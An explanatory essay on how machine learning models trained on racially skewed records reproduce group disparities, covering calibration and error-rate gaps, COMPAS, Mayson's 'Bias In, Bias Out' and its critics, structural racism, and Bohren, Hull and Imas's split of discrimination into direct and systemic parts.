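# How machine learning models trained on racially skewed data reproduce group disparities

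## How a model learns from records, and how racial gaps in its predictions are measured

Banks, courts, hospitals and employers base many decisions on statistical predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a defendant will return to court, or which patient will need costly care. Machine learning models learn to make such predictions from records of past cases. They often give different predictions for different racial groups, or predict less accurately for one group than for another. Research on the problem grew quickly after 2016, when the news outlet ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had marked Black people as high risk more often than white people, even though it did not take race as an input, as Benthall and Haynes (2018) point out in *Racial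 categories in machine learning*.

### From a table of past borrowers to a decision

Suppose a lender has a table of 10,000 past borrowers, with one row per borrower. Some columns hold features, the information the lender had when it made the loan: income, years in the current job, and whether the person had missed a payment on another debt. Another column holds the label, or target variable, which records whether the borrower later fell 90 days behind ("defaulted"). The outcome of interest, which is what the lender wants to know, may be slightly different, such as whether the loan will lose money. Supervised learning is the search for a rule that predicts the label well from the features.

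In a simplified example, the table has a single feature, whether the borrower missed a payment. Of past borrowers who missed a payment, 60 per cent defaulted, against 10 per cent of the rest. (These figures are invented and far too high for a real lender, but they keep the arithmetic simple.) The model must give everyone with a missed payment the same score. Defaults are labelled 1 and repayments 0, and the error is the squared difference between score and label. A score of 0.9 is close to the label for the 60 per cent who defaulted but far from it for the 40 per cent who repaid, so the average error is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. A score of 0.5 lowers the average error to 0.25, and a score of 0.6 lowers it to 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, the lowest possible. By the same reasoning, borrowers without a missed payment get a score of 0.1.

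The score with the smallest average error is the frequency of the event among similar people in the records. *Fairness and Machine Learning*, the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, compares this to a lookup table. With thirty features, a lookup table stops working, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features and most combinations match nobody in the records. A learning algorithm instead starts from a family of formulas, such as weighted sums of the features, and adjusts the weights until the average error over all the records is as small as possible. A richer family, such as neural networks, can capture subtler patterns, but it can also capture accidents of these particular 10,000 people, so developers check the finished model on records they kept out of the training.

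A model trained to minimise error uses patterns that improve its predictions, whatever their cause. If missed payments predict default, the model will use them in the same way whether that is because some borrowers are careless with money or because one group of borrowers had worse loans to begin with.

A new applicant with a missed payment now gets a score of 0.6. The score describes the whole group of people who receive it, and Barocas and colleagues warn against reading it as one person's own probability. To turn scores into decisions, the lender needs a threshold, which depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If refusing a good borrower costs the same as accepting a bad one, the threshold should be 0.5. Barocas and colleagues assume, for illustration, that the lender loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. A loan is then profitable on average only if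 the chance of default is below one in seven, or about 0.14, so the lender refuses the applicant with a score of 0.6 and accepts the one with 0.1.

### Different predictions and different accuracy

Now 200 new people apply, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. The model has no column for group. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume the lender scores everyone, lends to everyone regardless of score, and waits to see who defaults.

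| | Group A: repaid | Group A: defaulted | Group B: repaid | Group B: defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment (score 0.1) | 72 | 8 | 36 | 4 |
| Missed payment (score 0.6) | 8 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

The groups differ only in how many people have a missed payment on record, 20 in A and 60 in B. People with the same score default equally often in both groups. The standard measures have the following values, where "flagged" means a score above the threshold.

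| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group for whom the event occurs | 20/100 = 20% | 40/100 = 40% |
| Selection rate | Share of the group whom the model flags | 20/100 = 20% | 60/100 = 60% |
| Calibration, at score 0.6 | Share with the event among people given that score | 12/20 = 60% | 36/60 = 60% |
| Calibration, at score 0.1 | The same, for the lower score | 8/80 = 10% | 4/40 = 10% |
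| False positive rate | Share of people without the event whom the model flags | 8/80 = 10% | 24/60 = 40% |
| False negative rate | Share of people with the event whom the model misses | 8/20 = 40% | 4/40 = 10% |

One kind of racial gap is a difference in the predictions themselves. The average score is 0.2 in group A and 0.4 in group B, and the lender would refuse three times as many people from B. A gap like this can exist even when the model is right about each group on average, as it is here, because each group's average score equals its base rate.

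The other kind of gap is in accuracy. If every flag counts as a forecast of default, the model is right about 84 people in A and 72 in B, a difference that an overall figure of 78 per cent would hide. In B, most of the mistakes hurt people who would have repaid, whom the lender turns away at four times the rate it does in A. In A, the lender turns away eight people who would have repaid and loses money on eight who default.

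Calibration concerns whether a score means the same thing whoever receives it. This model passes. Had only 45 per cent of the B members with a score of 0.6 defaulted, the score would have overstated the risk of lending to them, and a lender relying on it would have refused some of them on false grounds. The example also shows a calibrated score with very unequal error rates, which is no quirk of the numbers: when base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot in general satisfy both standards. (Writers on credit often take repayment as the event to predict. That swaps the two error rates, and it causes a good deal of confusion.)

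Real credit scores show both kinds of gap. Barocas and colleagues analysed Federal Reserve statistics from 2003 on 174,047 people, of whom 133,165 were white, 18,274 Black, 14,702 Hispanic and 7,906 Asian. The label was a payment 90 days late, a new collection account or a new adverse public record. The distribution of scores differed strongly by race, and the scores separated good risks from bad ones noticeably better among white people than among Black people. When Barocas and colleagues set thresholds to maximise a lender's profit at the six-to-one cost ratio, Asian applicants who would repay were twice as likely to get the loan as Black applicants who would repay. But people with equal scores repaid at fairly similar rates whatever their race, so the score was close to calibrated.

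That last result is common because a model that minimises error, like the lookup table, reproduces the frequencies in its records. It therefore tends to be calibrated for any group that its features let it identify. Barocas and colleagues trained an off-the-shelf model to predict income from census survey data for California, Texas and Florida, without any fairness adjustment, and its scores were close to calibrated for white, Black and Asian people. But calibration is measured against the label, so if the label records the outcome of interest less accurately for one group than for another, a calibrated model can still mislead about that group. Error rates have the same weakness because they also count mistakes against the recorded event.

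### What the records mean by race

Calculating any figure in the second table requires information about each person's group, even if the model never receives it. Sometimes people have reported their own race, but often they have not. The Federal Reserve's credit data used the race people had reported to the Social Security Administration. By contrast, only about 6 per cent of LinkedIn's American members have told the company their race or ethnicity, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026). To check its ranking systems for gaps, LinkedIn estimates the other members' race or ethnicity from surname and location, using census tables. Each of these members is assigned a probability for each of six categories and counts towards each category's average in proportion to that probability.

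In other records, an official or an annotator assigns the person's race. The race column in the COMPAS data came from the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida. One of the ProPublica journalists told Hanna, Denton and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified defendants (*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, 2020). Police elsewhere may record race based on what the person says, a state document or how the person looks to an officer, and the same person's recorded race can differ between records within a single jurisdiction. In datasets of faces, annotators label each picture by race. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) compared four such datasets and found that some racial categories were defined much more consistently than others.

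In American administrative health databases, race and ethnicity are more likely to be recorded wrongly for patients who are not white, as Were, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health*. Such mistakes can make the measured gap smaller than the real one. If a clerk had filed ten random members of A under B, and ten of B under A, the selection rates in the example would have been 24 and 56 per cent instead of 20 and 60, even though the lender's decisions were the same.

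Most scholars who have studied the question say there is no underlying physical fact about a person's race for these methods to get right. Were and colleagues write that races do not correspond to discrete genetic groups, and that the categories differ between countries and change over time. Benthall and Haynes trace the changes in American law and censuses. The census counted "mulattoes" in 1870 and "quadroons" in 1890, but by 1930 it put everyone with any known African ancestry into one category. In 1923 the Supreme Court held that Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in India, could not become a citizen because he was not white, even though he was Caucasian.

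Race is still real despite all this. A classification that decides who may become a citizen has large effects, and those effects end up in the records from which models learn. But all this does mean that the right way to measure race depends on the question. Hanna and colleagues, adapting a scheme from sociology, suggest using race as an observer perceives it to study racial profiling, and the box a person ticks on a form to study disease rates.

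Researchers on fairness in machine learning have mostly not explained their choice of racial categories. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, read 60 papers published between 2018 and 2020 at the field's main conference, FAccT. Twenty-four used specific racial categories, in 14 different schemes, and nine of those 24 gave some reason for their choice. The most common approach was to compare Black people with white people and exclude everyone else. Only three papers reported how they had handled people of more than one race. Racial gaps reported in different papers may therefore be between different groups. The categories also differ between the two standard test datasets. COMPAS has a Hispanic category, but the race column in Adult, a table of incomes from the 1994 US census database, does not. *Statistical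 and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still used both datasets. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) kept only the African-American and Caucasian defendants when it measured racial gaps in COMPAS.

Both datasets are American, and so is most of the evidence. *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023), a survey of 128 papers from the same conference, described its view of science as largely US-centric, and Barocas and colleagues list their reliance on American law and institutions among the serious limitations of their book. The arithmetic in the two tables holds in any country, but researchers have to measure in each country how large the gaps are and which groups they fall between.

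### Where skew can enter

In the lender's case there are six places to look:

- The institutions behind the data. If employers paid members of B less, or earlier lenders charged them more, more of them will have missed payments, and the table will record this accurately.
- The label. Falling 90 days behind is not the same as costing the lender money, just as an arrest is not the same as a crime. The law professor Sandra Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), calls the target variable the key to racial disparity in prediction.
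- The selection of records. Outside an invented example, the lender learns how a loan turned out only if it made the loan.
- The amount and quality of data. A smaller group supplies fewer rows, and its rows may contain more gaps and errors.
- The features. An address can carry much of the information that a race column would have held.
- The use of the score. The lender chooses the threshold, a loan officer may overrule it for some applicants and not for others, and a high score could prompt an offer of easier terms as well as a refusal.

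## Mayson's argument that prediction carries an unequal past forward

Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* is mainly about criminal courts. Parole boards in the United States began using statistical risk scores in the 1930s, and by 2019 similar tools had spread to policing, charging, bail and sentencing. Most were simple checklists, though some used machine learning. Civil rights groups objected that the tools would rate Black defendants as riskier than white ones. Mayson agrees that they will, but thinks the cause is prediction itself, whether by a judge or a computer.

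### From unequal records to unequal predictions

Mayson compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. A forecaster has to predict rearrest from past cases, by finding traits that were associated with it, such as youth or a long criminal record, and assuming that the association will continue. If police rearrested members of one group more often, those traits will usually be more common in that group, and a model that uses them well will give the group higher scores.

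For average scores, Mayson's conclusion follows almost arithmetically. In the lender's example, each group's average score equalled its base rate, as it does for any score calibrated by group. Suppose two groups are the same size, and police rearrest 6 per cent of one and 12 per cent of the other. A model with no useful features would give everyone a score of 9 per cent, which would leave no gap between the groups but make the scores worthless. A model that predicted every rearrest correctly would produce group averages of exactly 6 and 12 per cent.

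In Broward County, about 60 per cent of the defendants COMPAS marked as high risk were arrested again within two years, and the rate was about the same for Black and white defendants. Mayson infers that the racial gap in the forecasts came from a racial gap in arrests.

A judge who looks at a criminal record before setting bail is also reasoning from past cases, many of them half remembered, and if arrests were unequal in those cases, the judge's expectations will be too. Mayson calls this kind of reasoning a cloudier mirror. Researchers can run a formula on thousands of cases and measure the gap it produces, which is much harder to do with a judge's reasoning.

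The argument depends on conditions staying as they are. If a city stopped arresting people for possessing marijuana, a tool built on its older records would keep predicting arrests that police no longer made.

### Distortion and real difference

The event a model learns to predict therefore matters a great deal. Most tools predict arrest, usually for any offence within a set period, though developers often describe them as predicting crime. The tools rely on arrests because nobody has a list of who committed past crimes. Some arrests are mistaken, most crimes go unreported, and in national police data for 2017 arrests cleared only 45.6 per cent of violent offences and 17.6 per cent of property offences.

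Mayson calculated 2017 arrest rates from FBI arrest totals and census population estimates. These data have serious limitations but were the best national figures available. Relative to population, police arrested Black people at least twice as often as white people in every offense category except drunk driving, liquor law violations and drunkenness. For murder and robbery, the ratio was about seven to one.

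Such a gap can arise because police arrest one group more often for the same conduct. Arrest is then a skewed measure of crime, and Mayson calls the resulting gap in predictions "distortion". Poorer data about one group can also cause distortion. The gap can instead arise because members of one group commit the offence more often, in which case the prediction reflects a real difference in offending.

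Mayson gives examples of racial gaps in arrests that don't reflect differences in offending, and of crimes whose rates do differ by race. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it far more often. Federal investigators found racial gaps in arrests in New Orleans, Ferguson and Baltimore that differences in crime could not explain. Rates of gun homicide, however, have been higher in Black communities than in white ones, by a margin that varies between states, and white men have committed most of the country's mass shootings. People in senior finance jobs, who are disproportionately white men, commit an outsized share of high-stakes financial crime. The choice of offence therefore affects which group looks dangerous.

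Some researchers think that arrests for violence reflect offending fairly well. Mayson takes no position on how much of the racial gap in these arrests reflects a real difference in offending: "I have neither the data nor the expertise to judge." But Mayson says that a real difference would not show that any race has an innate propensity to crime. Where crimes of poverty and desperation are more common in one group, Mayson attributes this to segregation and to a long denial of resources and opportunity.

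The two causes call for different responses. Better data or a better label can, at least in theory, remove distortion. If the groups really do commit an offence at different rates, correcting the data will not close the gap, though an accurate prediction may still help a city decide where to spend money on preventing violence.

### Why arrest records alone cannot separate the two

Leaving mistaken arrests aside, a group's recorded rate is its offending rate multiplied by the share of its offenders whom police detect. Suppose the records show arrest rates of 6 per cent in group A and 12 per cent in group B. All three of these invented scenarios would produce those records:

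| Scenario | A: offend | A: detected | A: recorded | B: offend | B: detected | B: recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal offending | 20% | 30% | 6% | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Equal detection | 10% | 60% | 6% | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| More offending in A | 20% | 30% | 6% | 15% | 80% | 12% |

The whole gap in arrests comes from unequal detection if the two groups offend at the same rate, but it reflects a real difference in offending if their offenses are detected at the same rate. In the last row, members of A offend more often than members of B, although A's arrest figure is lower. A larger table of arrests would only make the 6 and the 12 more precise, because each group's offending and detection rates would still be unknown.

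A model trained on these records would be the same in all three scenarios and could be calibrated against arrests in each, but its scores would correspond to different chances of offending. Suppose one person from each group has a 12 per cent chance of arrest, and police detect all offenders within a group at the same rate. If the groups offend equally, the person from A has a 40 per cent chance of offending (0.12 ÷ 0.30) and the person from B has a 20 per cent chance (0.12 ÷ 0.60). If police detect offenders in both groups at the same rate, both people have a 20 per cent chance.

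To choose between the scenarios, researchers need evidence from outside the arrest records. Some compare arrests with the crimes that victims report. Mayson points out that this check can also fail, because if white victims of domestic violence call the police less often, reports and arrests will agree but both will be skewed. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) instead tried to estimate the number of offences that never led to an arrest.

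In *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) reviewed the extensive research on racial differences in arrest as a measure of crime. They found that most tests of risk tools for racial bias treat arrest as an unbiased measure of offending, and that few researchers had tried to measure how much bias the arrest records cause. The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson goes further than Mayson in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021). He thinks that distortion and real differences each surely explain a significant part of the gaps in predictions, because an unjust society will affect people's lives as well as the records about them. That seems right in general, but it does not establish how much each contributes to the gap for a particular tool.

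### The remedies Mayson rejects

Critics of risk tools have mostly asked for one of three changes, and Mayson thinks each would leave the problem in place or make it worse.

One proposed remedy is to remove race, and anything closely correlated with it, from the inputs. Mayson replies that whatever predicts an unequal event will tend to be unequal too, so removing the correlation with race also removes predictive power. Ignoring race can even hurt Black defendants. In New Orleans, Mayson writes, three past arrests were weak evidence about a Black man, because police arrested Black men all the time for trivial things, while a white man with three arrests was unusual. A model without race as an input has to treat the two records alike.

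Another is to adjust the outputs until the groups have equal rates of high-risk labels, or equal error rates. If the gap is distortion, the right adjustment depends on how large the distortion is, which is usually unknown. In the table, the first scenario calls for halving B's scores relative to A's, and the second for leaving them alone. If the gap is real, equal error rates will probably require a different threshold for each race. Mayson imagines a court that labels white defendants high risk at a 15 per cent chance of rearrest or higher, and Black defendants at 25 per cent or higher. A white defendant with a 20 per cent chance would get the label, but a Black defendant with the same chance would not. Mayson considers this a rejection of risk assessment, and thinks anyone who wants to reject it should do so openly.

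Lastly, courts could stop using algorithms and rely on judges, who try to predict the same events from much the same facts and whose reasoning is harder to inspect. Mayson expects judges to produce larger racial gaps, but concedes that the evidence for algorithms' greater accuracy is "not watertight".

### Predicting less and helping more

Mayson first proposes that courts stop predicting "any arrest", because the typical arrest is for something too minor to matter and the racial skew is too great. They should instead predict something closer to the harm they want to prevent, such as violent crime, and only if the data represent it fairly. Where no such data exist, the state should not use any prediction, even a judge's, to justify coercion.

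This limit may rule out more than it first appears to. Serious violence is rare, so it is hard to predict. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission concluded that it could not predict violence accurately enough to justify giving judges the scores. Arrests for violence may also be skewed, and the table shows why arrest records alone cannot rule this out. Mayson calls this worry "a profound objection" and accepts that it might make some or all crimes impossible to predict. But Mayson does not say how much distortion is too much, and a judge deciding on bail can hardly avoid forming some expectation about the defendant.

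For the predictions that remain, Mayson wants courts to change how they respond. A high score estimates probability, not blame, so it cannot justify punishment by itself. And if crime and arrest are concentrated among disadvantaged people, detaining those with high scores adds to the disadvantage that produced the scores. Mayson would have courts ask by default what a person needs to stay out of trouble, such as housing, work, drug treatment or a driving licence. They could still detain the few who pose an acute threat. A false positive would then do much less harm, since the person would be offered help instead of being detained.

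The main example is Supervision to Aid Reentry (STAR), a federal court programme in eastern Pennsylvania. It takes people leaving prison whom a federal tool rates at medium to high risk of violent crime. A judge asks how the court can help, and staff and volunteers work on housing, jobs, training and old traffic fines. Over eleven years, 15 per cent of participants had a new arrest or lost their parole, compared with 35.8 per cent of similar people who did not enrol. That is a large difference, but the figures come from the programme's own annual report, and people who join may differ from people who do not. (Mayson, who once volunteered there, also gives a figure of 9 per cent for graduates. That one is less informative because it leaves out everyone who failed to finish.)

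Mayson also cites an estimate by the sociologist Patrick Sharkey and colleagues that ten more community organisations per 100,000 residents cut a city's murder rate by 9 per cent and its violent crime rate by 6 per cent. They tried to isolate the organisations' causal effect, so their study is better evidence that support can lower risk. But it concerns whole communities and does not show that courts should use individual scores to decide whom to help.

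### Objections to the proposal

Kallie Klein, then a law student at Yale, reviewed the article in the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Algorithms, Race, and Reentry*. Klein accepts most of Mayson's account of the tools but doubts that the remedy is practical. STAR relies on intensive work and on volunteers from nearby universities, which many rural counties do not have. Some places would refuse to pay, and Mayson offers no alternative for courts that keep the scores and go on detaining people. Mayson partly anticipates this by warning that in policing programmes that promised likely offenders both help and harsher penalties, the help tended to disappear.

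Klein also argues that support can be a form of control. If a state makes treatment or classes compulsory for people with high scores, it will intrude more often on the lives of Black people, and a false positive will again burden the person flagged. Voluntary offers, like the referrals in New York City's supervised release programme, largely avoid this.

Mayson's limit on what to predict still matters when the response to a prediction is support, because distorted predictions can then harm people by missing their need for help. Eidelson mentions the case of a hospital that gives extra care to the patients with the highest predicted costs. It will favour patients who are likely to use more health care, who are disproportionately white, over others who are just as sick.

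The legal scholar Jessica Eaglin makes a more basic criticism in *Racializing Algorithms* (2023), which uses Mayson's article as the leading example of how legal scholars defend risk tools. These scholars compare the tool with a judge who may be prejudiced, and Eaglin argues that the comparison makes racial inequality look like the work of biased individuals. The tool then seems necessary and almost free, and other reforms, such as investment in institutions of care, get less attention. But the federal government has spent heavily on criminal justice technology since the late 1960s, including the databases of criminal records from which developers build the tools.

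This is partly unfair to Mayson, who traces crime to segregation and deprivation and suggests investing in schools, jobs and housing. But Eaglin is right about the comparison. When Mayson argues against abandoning algorithms, the only alternative she considers is the judge's own prediction. A state could also release most defendants without predicting anything, or try cases sooner so that there is less time for a rearrest. Mayson herself recommends faster trials as a way to reduce risk.

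Eaglin also objects that people who want race excluded from the inputs and people who want it included both treat racial categories as fixed facts. Someone has to assign defendants to those categories, and a law that allows race as an input gives toolmakers that power. Mayson's demand that scores be equally accurate for each race has the same problem. Eaglin does not conclude that courts should simply abolish the tools, because the assumptions about race could survive abolition. Eaglin admits that this may not satisfy readers who want a legal fix.

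Eidelson's main argument would apply even if the data were perfect. When disadvantage follows a visible trait such as race, employers start to use the trait as a clue to skill. Members of the group expect rejection and invest less in training, which makes the clue more accurate. Segregation spreads the losses, because people depend on relatives and neighbours for money, contacts and knowledge of how to succeed. Even an employer who knew exactly which applicants would perform best, and hired them, would help keep this pattern going. Real predictions make the pattern worse, since members of disadvantaged groups who would succeed tend to look less like the people who succeeded before.

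Eidelson concludes that institutions sometimes have good reason to discount even accurate predictions when they hand out opportunities, provided that doing so reduces the pattern of inequality. Relaxing lending rules might not reduce it if many Black borrowers ended up in foreclosure. Mayson would keep the prediction accurate and change the response to it. A court can do this if it can offer help to everyone with a high score, but an employer with one job to fill must turn the other applicants away. Mayson allows for such cases by saying that algorithms used to allocate loans, housing or education may serve aims other than reflecting the past, but does not specify them.

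Mayson and Eidelson also differ on why it is wrong to hold a disadvantage against someone. Mayson cites the philosopher Deborah Hellman, who argues that people have a duty not to compound earlier injustice. In one of Hellman's examples, a state refuses a prisoner early release because the prisoner was abused as a child, which predicts reoffending. The refusal adds to the harm of the abuse and is based on it. Eidelson changes the example so that the state uses a personality test, on which the prisoner scores badly because of the abuse. The state is then not concerned with the abuse itself, and Eidelson sees no special wrong in the refusal. Hellman replied that their intuitions may simply differ. If Eidelson is right, the case for support over restraint depends on whether support does more to reduce crime and disadvantage, and the STAR figures are not enough to settle that.

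## How structural racism shapes the records before any model is trained

Where groups do differ in how often their members commit crimes or default on loans, Mayson attributes the difference to segregation and long deprivation, but does not trace those causes much further. Sociologists, legal scholars and public health researchers have done so in work on structural racism. The term means that connected institutions such as housing, schooling, policing and health care produce racial inequality, whether or not anyone now intends it.

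### What the concept means

The sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva gave a structural account of racism in *Rethinking Racism* (1997). He argued that in some societies a person's racial category partly determines their work, political power and social standing. The group that benefits has an interest in keeping this arrangement, and racist beliefs help to justify it. Many social scientists had instead treated racism as a set of false beliefs held by some individuals.

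Barbara Reskin's *The Race Discrimination System* (2012) focuses on how discrimination in one area of life affects others. Housing discrimination affects which school a child attends, schooling affects jobs, and a job affects where a family can afford to live. A reform in one area may therefore achieve little while the others stay the same. Daria Roithmayr's *Reproducing Racism* (2014) draws on the economics of monopoly, in which a company that gained its lead unfairly can keep it long after it stops cheating. Roithmayr thinks white advantage renews itself in a similar way, as parents help their children buy houses and workers recommend their friends for jobs.

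In public health, *Plausible counterfactuals in the study of structural racism and population health*, by Vable, Bailey and Raifman, begins its reading list with a 2017 definition of structural racism by Bailey and other colleagues as "the totality of ways in which societies foster racial discrimination" through systems that reinforce one another, including housing, education, credit, health care and criminal justice. *How Structural Racism Works*, by Bailey, Feldman and Bassett, picks out three such areas: segregated housing, mass incarceration and police violence, and unequal medical care. They write that the harms in all three have a long history, involve several institutions and depend on racist stereotypes. Roithmayr's account relies much less on stereotypes, because recommending a friend for a job can preserve a racial gap even if nobody involved thinks about race.

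### From a segregated neighbourhood to a loan application

In the lender's example, 20 of 100 people in group A and 60 of 100 in group B had a missed payment on record. Such a gap could begin with housing. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a federal agency, mapped American neighbourhoods by lending risk. Tang, London and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* that the agency drew district boundaries explicitly according to residents' race. Redlining, the practice of withholding mortgages from such districts, channelled Black households into particular neighbourhoods and made it harder for them to build wealth by owning a home.

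American public schools get much of their money from local property taxes, so a district with cheap houses raises less, although state and federal aid makes up the difference in some places. Children at worse schools tend to leave with fewer qualifications, and their neighbours may know of fewer good jobs. As adults they are more likely to have low incomes and short job histories, and lenders record both.

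Family wealth also affects the credit record. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 of every 100 people in each group receive a large unexpected bill. In group A, 50 of the 70 can pay it from savings or borrow from relatives, and the other 20 miss a payment on another debt. In group B, only 10 can do so, and 60 miss a payment. These numbers match the lender's figures, even though people in group B were no more careless than people in group A.

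As before, a model trained on these records leads the lender to refuse three times as many people from B, although its scores are calibrated. Mayson would find no distortion in the predictions, because they reflect a real difference in defaults. Writers on structural racism would count that difference as part of the injustice, however accurately the lender recorded it. Mayson might well agree about the origins of the difference, since the case for support over restraint partly rests on them. But an auditor who used only Mayson's test would approve this model's data, while Reskin would want to know what had happened to the people in B before they applied.

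Some links in the chain have better evidence than others. Tang and colleagues mention a randomised experiment in which help with moving to another neighbourhood improved people's physical health. This is good evidence that neighbourhoods affect health, but it shows little about credit. Researchers often use the HOLC maps as a proxy for structural racism, but according to Climate and Community's *Lessons from the study of redlining and health for green housing investment*, the agency did not grade most of today's segregated, majority-Black neighbourhoods with the lowest life expectancy as "hazardous". A study that relied on the maps would miss those neighbourhoods and any later policies that harmed them.

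### Why a model may fail somewhere else

In *Teaching Yourself about Structural Racism Will Improve Your Machine Learning*, Robinson, Renson and Naimi (2020) argue that researchers in almost every area of health need to understand structural racism if their findings are to generalise to people outside the original data.

A causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, helps to explain why. Imagine a hospital that predicts which patients will need emergency care and uses missed appointments as a feature. Patients miss appointments for two reasons:

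- segregation → long journey to the clinic → missed appointment
- severe illness → missed appointment, and severe illness → emergency care

Suppose 10 per cent of the patients who missed an appointment because of the journey later need emergency care, against 50 per cent of those who were too ill to come. In the hospital's city, the journey causes 80 of every 100 missed appointments and illness causes 20. The model therefore gives everyone who missed one a score of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 per cent. In a second city, which has clinics in every neighbourhood, the proportions are reversed, so the correct score is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 42 per cent. A hospital there that bought the model would underestimate these patients' risk by more than half.

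The same thing can happen between groups within one city. If the journey explained 80 per cent of Black patients' missed appointments and 20 per cent of white patients', and equal numbers of each missed one, the model would give them all a score of 30 per cent, which is too high for the Black patients and too low for the white ones. Adding race as a feature would correct the scores in that city, but would fail wherever the clinics were in different places. A modeller who knew why some patients lived so far from a clinic might record journey times instead, and could then distinguish patients who missed appointments because of the journey from those who missed them for other reasons in both cities.

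The example supports Robinson and colleagues' argument in principle. But their article is a commentary, and measuring how much such knowledge improves real models would require tests in new hospitals.

Drawing a causal diagram is harder when it has to include race. Howe, Bailey and colleagues (2022) observe in *Recommendations for Using Causal Diagrams to Study Racial Health Disparities* that many scholars want researchers to study racism as the root cause, but that researchers have lacked clear guidance on how to show this in a diagram. An essay in Phenomenal World (2020) uses the example of a labour market that sorts workers by race. A researcher can draw a worker's position in that market as a separate step between race and wages, or include it in a single arrow from race to wages. The facts are the same in both diagrams, but the "direct effect" of race is larger in the second.

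### Splitting a gap into direct and systemic parts

Economists usually look for discrimination by comparing people whose qualifications are the same on paper. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, developed a way to measure what this comparison leaves out when earlier discrimination has affected the qualifications. Bohren, Hull and Imas's 2024 manuscript of *Systemic Discrimination* contains three definitions:

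- Direct discrimination is a difference in how a decision-maker treats members of two groups when all the other information about them is the same.
- Total discrimination is the gap in average treatment between members of two groups who have the same "reference qualification", a starting point that the researcher chooses.
- Systemic discrimination is the part of the total gap that would remain if the decision-maker applied one group's rule to everyone. It comes from direct discrimination in other decisions.

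Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan, and all 200 are equally qualified, meaning equally able to repay. The lender cannot observe this ability, so it relies on whether applicants have a credit history. Fewer applicants from B have a credit history because earlier lenders turned away more people from that group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a credit history | 80 | 40 |
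| Approval rate with a history | 90% | 85% |
| Approval rate without a history | 50% | 30% |
| Overall approval rate | 82% | 52% |

The total gap is 30 points. If the lender applied A's rule to B, it would approve 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 66 per cent of B, so the systemic part is 82 − 66 = 16 points and the direct part is 66 − 52 = 14. Applying B's rule to A instead gives an approval rate of 74 per cent, a systemic part of 22 points and a direct part of 8. Both splits are valid, and Bohren and colleagues also offer their average, here 19 and 11.

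If the lender replaces its loan officers with a model that ignores race and follows A's rule, direct discrimination disappears, but 16 points of the gap remain. A study that compared only people with the same credit history would find no gap.

Whether to make that comparison is disputed. Chicago Booth reports that the journalist Michael Hobbes mocked two studies that controlled for applicants' credit scores and debts, saying they looked for racism only after removing the effects of every other racist system. That is a little unfair, because a regulator who wants to know whether loan officers treat similar applicants alike should control for credit scores, though someone who wants to know why equally reliable people get fewer loans should not.

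Bohren and colleagues use an invented clinic to show that the size and direction of a measured disparity depend on where the comparison starts. A nurse records each patient's history, and a doctor reads the file and decides whether to recommend screening for bowel cancer. Three economists study the clinic and reach different but correct results. The first gives doctors identical files and finds that they recommend screening somewhat more often for Black patients. The second has Black and white patients tell the nurse identical histories and finds that doctors slightly favour white patients, because the nurse described white patients' histories in more serious language. The third compares patients with the same actual cancer status and finds a large gap in favour of white patients, because Black patients' families had seen doctors less often, so the patients knew less about cancer among their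 relatives.

The starting point also determines whether an accurately recorded difference counts as discrimination. If researchers compare people who are equally able to repay now, they count only differences in the signals about that ability, such as the missing credit histories in the table. Bohren and colleagues call this part informational, and Mayson's distortion is close to it. If researchers start earlier, for instance with children who were equally able when they entered school, they also count discrimination that later reduced some people's ability to repay. Bohren and colleagues call this added part technological, and the chain from segregated housing to missed payments is largely an example of it.

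An earlier version of *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) illustrates informational systemic discrimination with the Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Duke Power required a high school diploma from employees who wanted to transfer to other jobs in the company. The rule was the same for everyone, but fewer Black employees had diplomas, partly because of discrimination in schools. The diploma had no bearing on whether employees could do the work, and the Court ruled against the company.

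### Two field experiments on hiring

In an ordinary audit, researchers send employers identical applications under different names. Bohren and colleagues' iterated audit does this at more than one stage and also measures how an early decision affects a later one.

In the first experiment, researchers sent invented applications to firms in the automotive industry, the sector where earlier studies had found the largest racial gap in callbacks. They varied whether the applicant's name was distinctively white or Black and whether the applicant had already held a similar job.

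| | White names: called back | Black names: called back | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| One earlier job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

The gap among experienced applicants was four points, but that figure leaves out people who never got a first job, and firms were much less likely to call back Black applicants for one. To estimate how many applicants would get a first job, Bohren and colleagues counted local openings (the median was eight) and surveyed 107 hiring managers. The managers estimated that 55 per cent of callbacks to people without experience led to an offer, compared with 71 per cent for people with experience.

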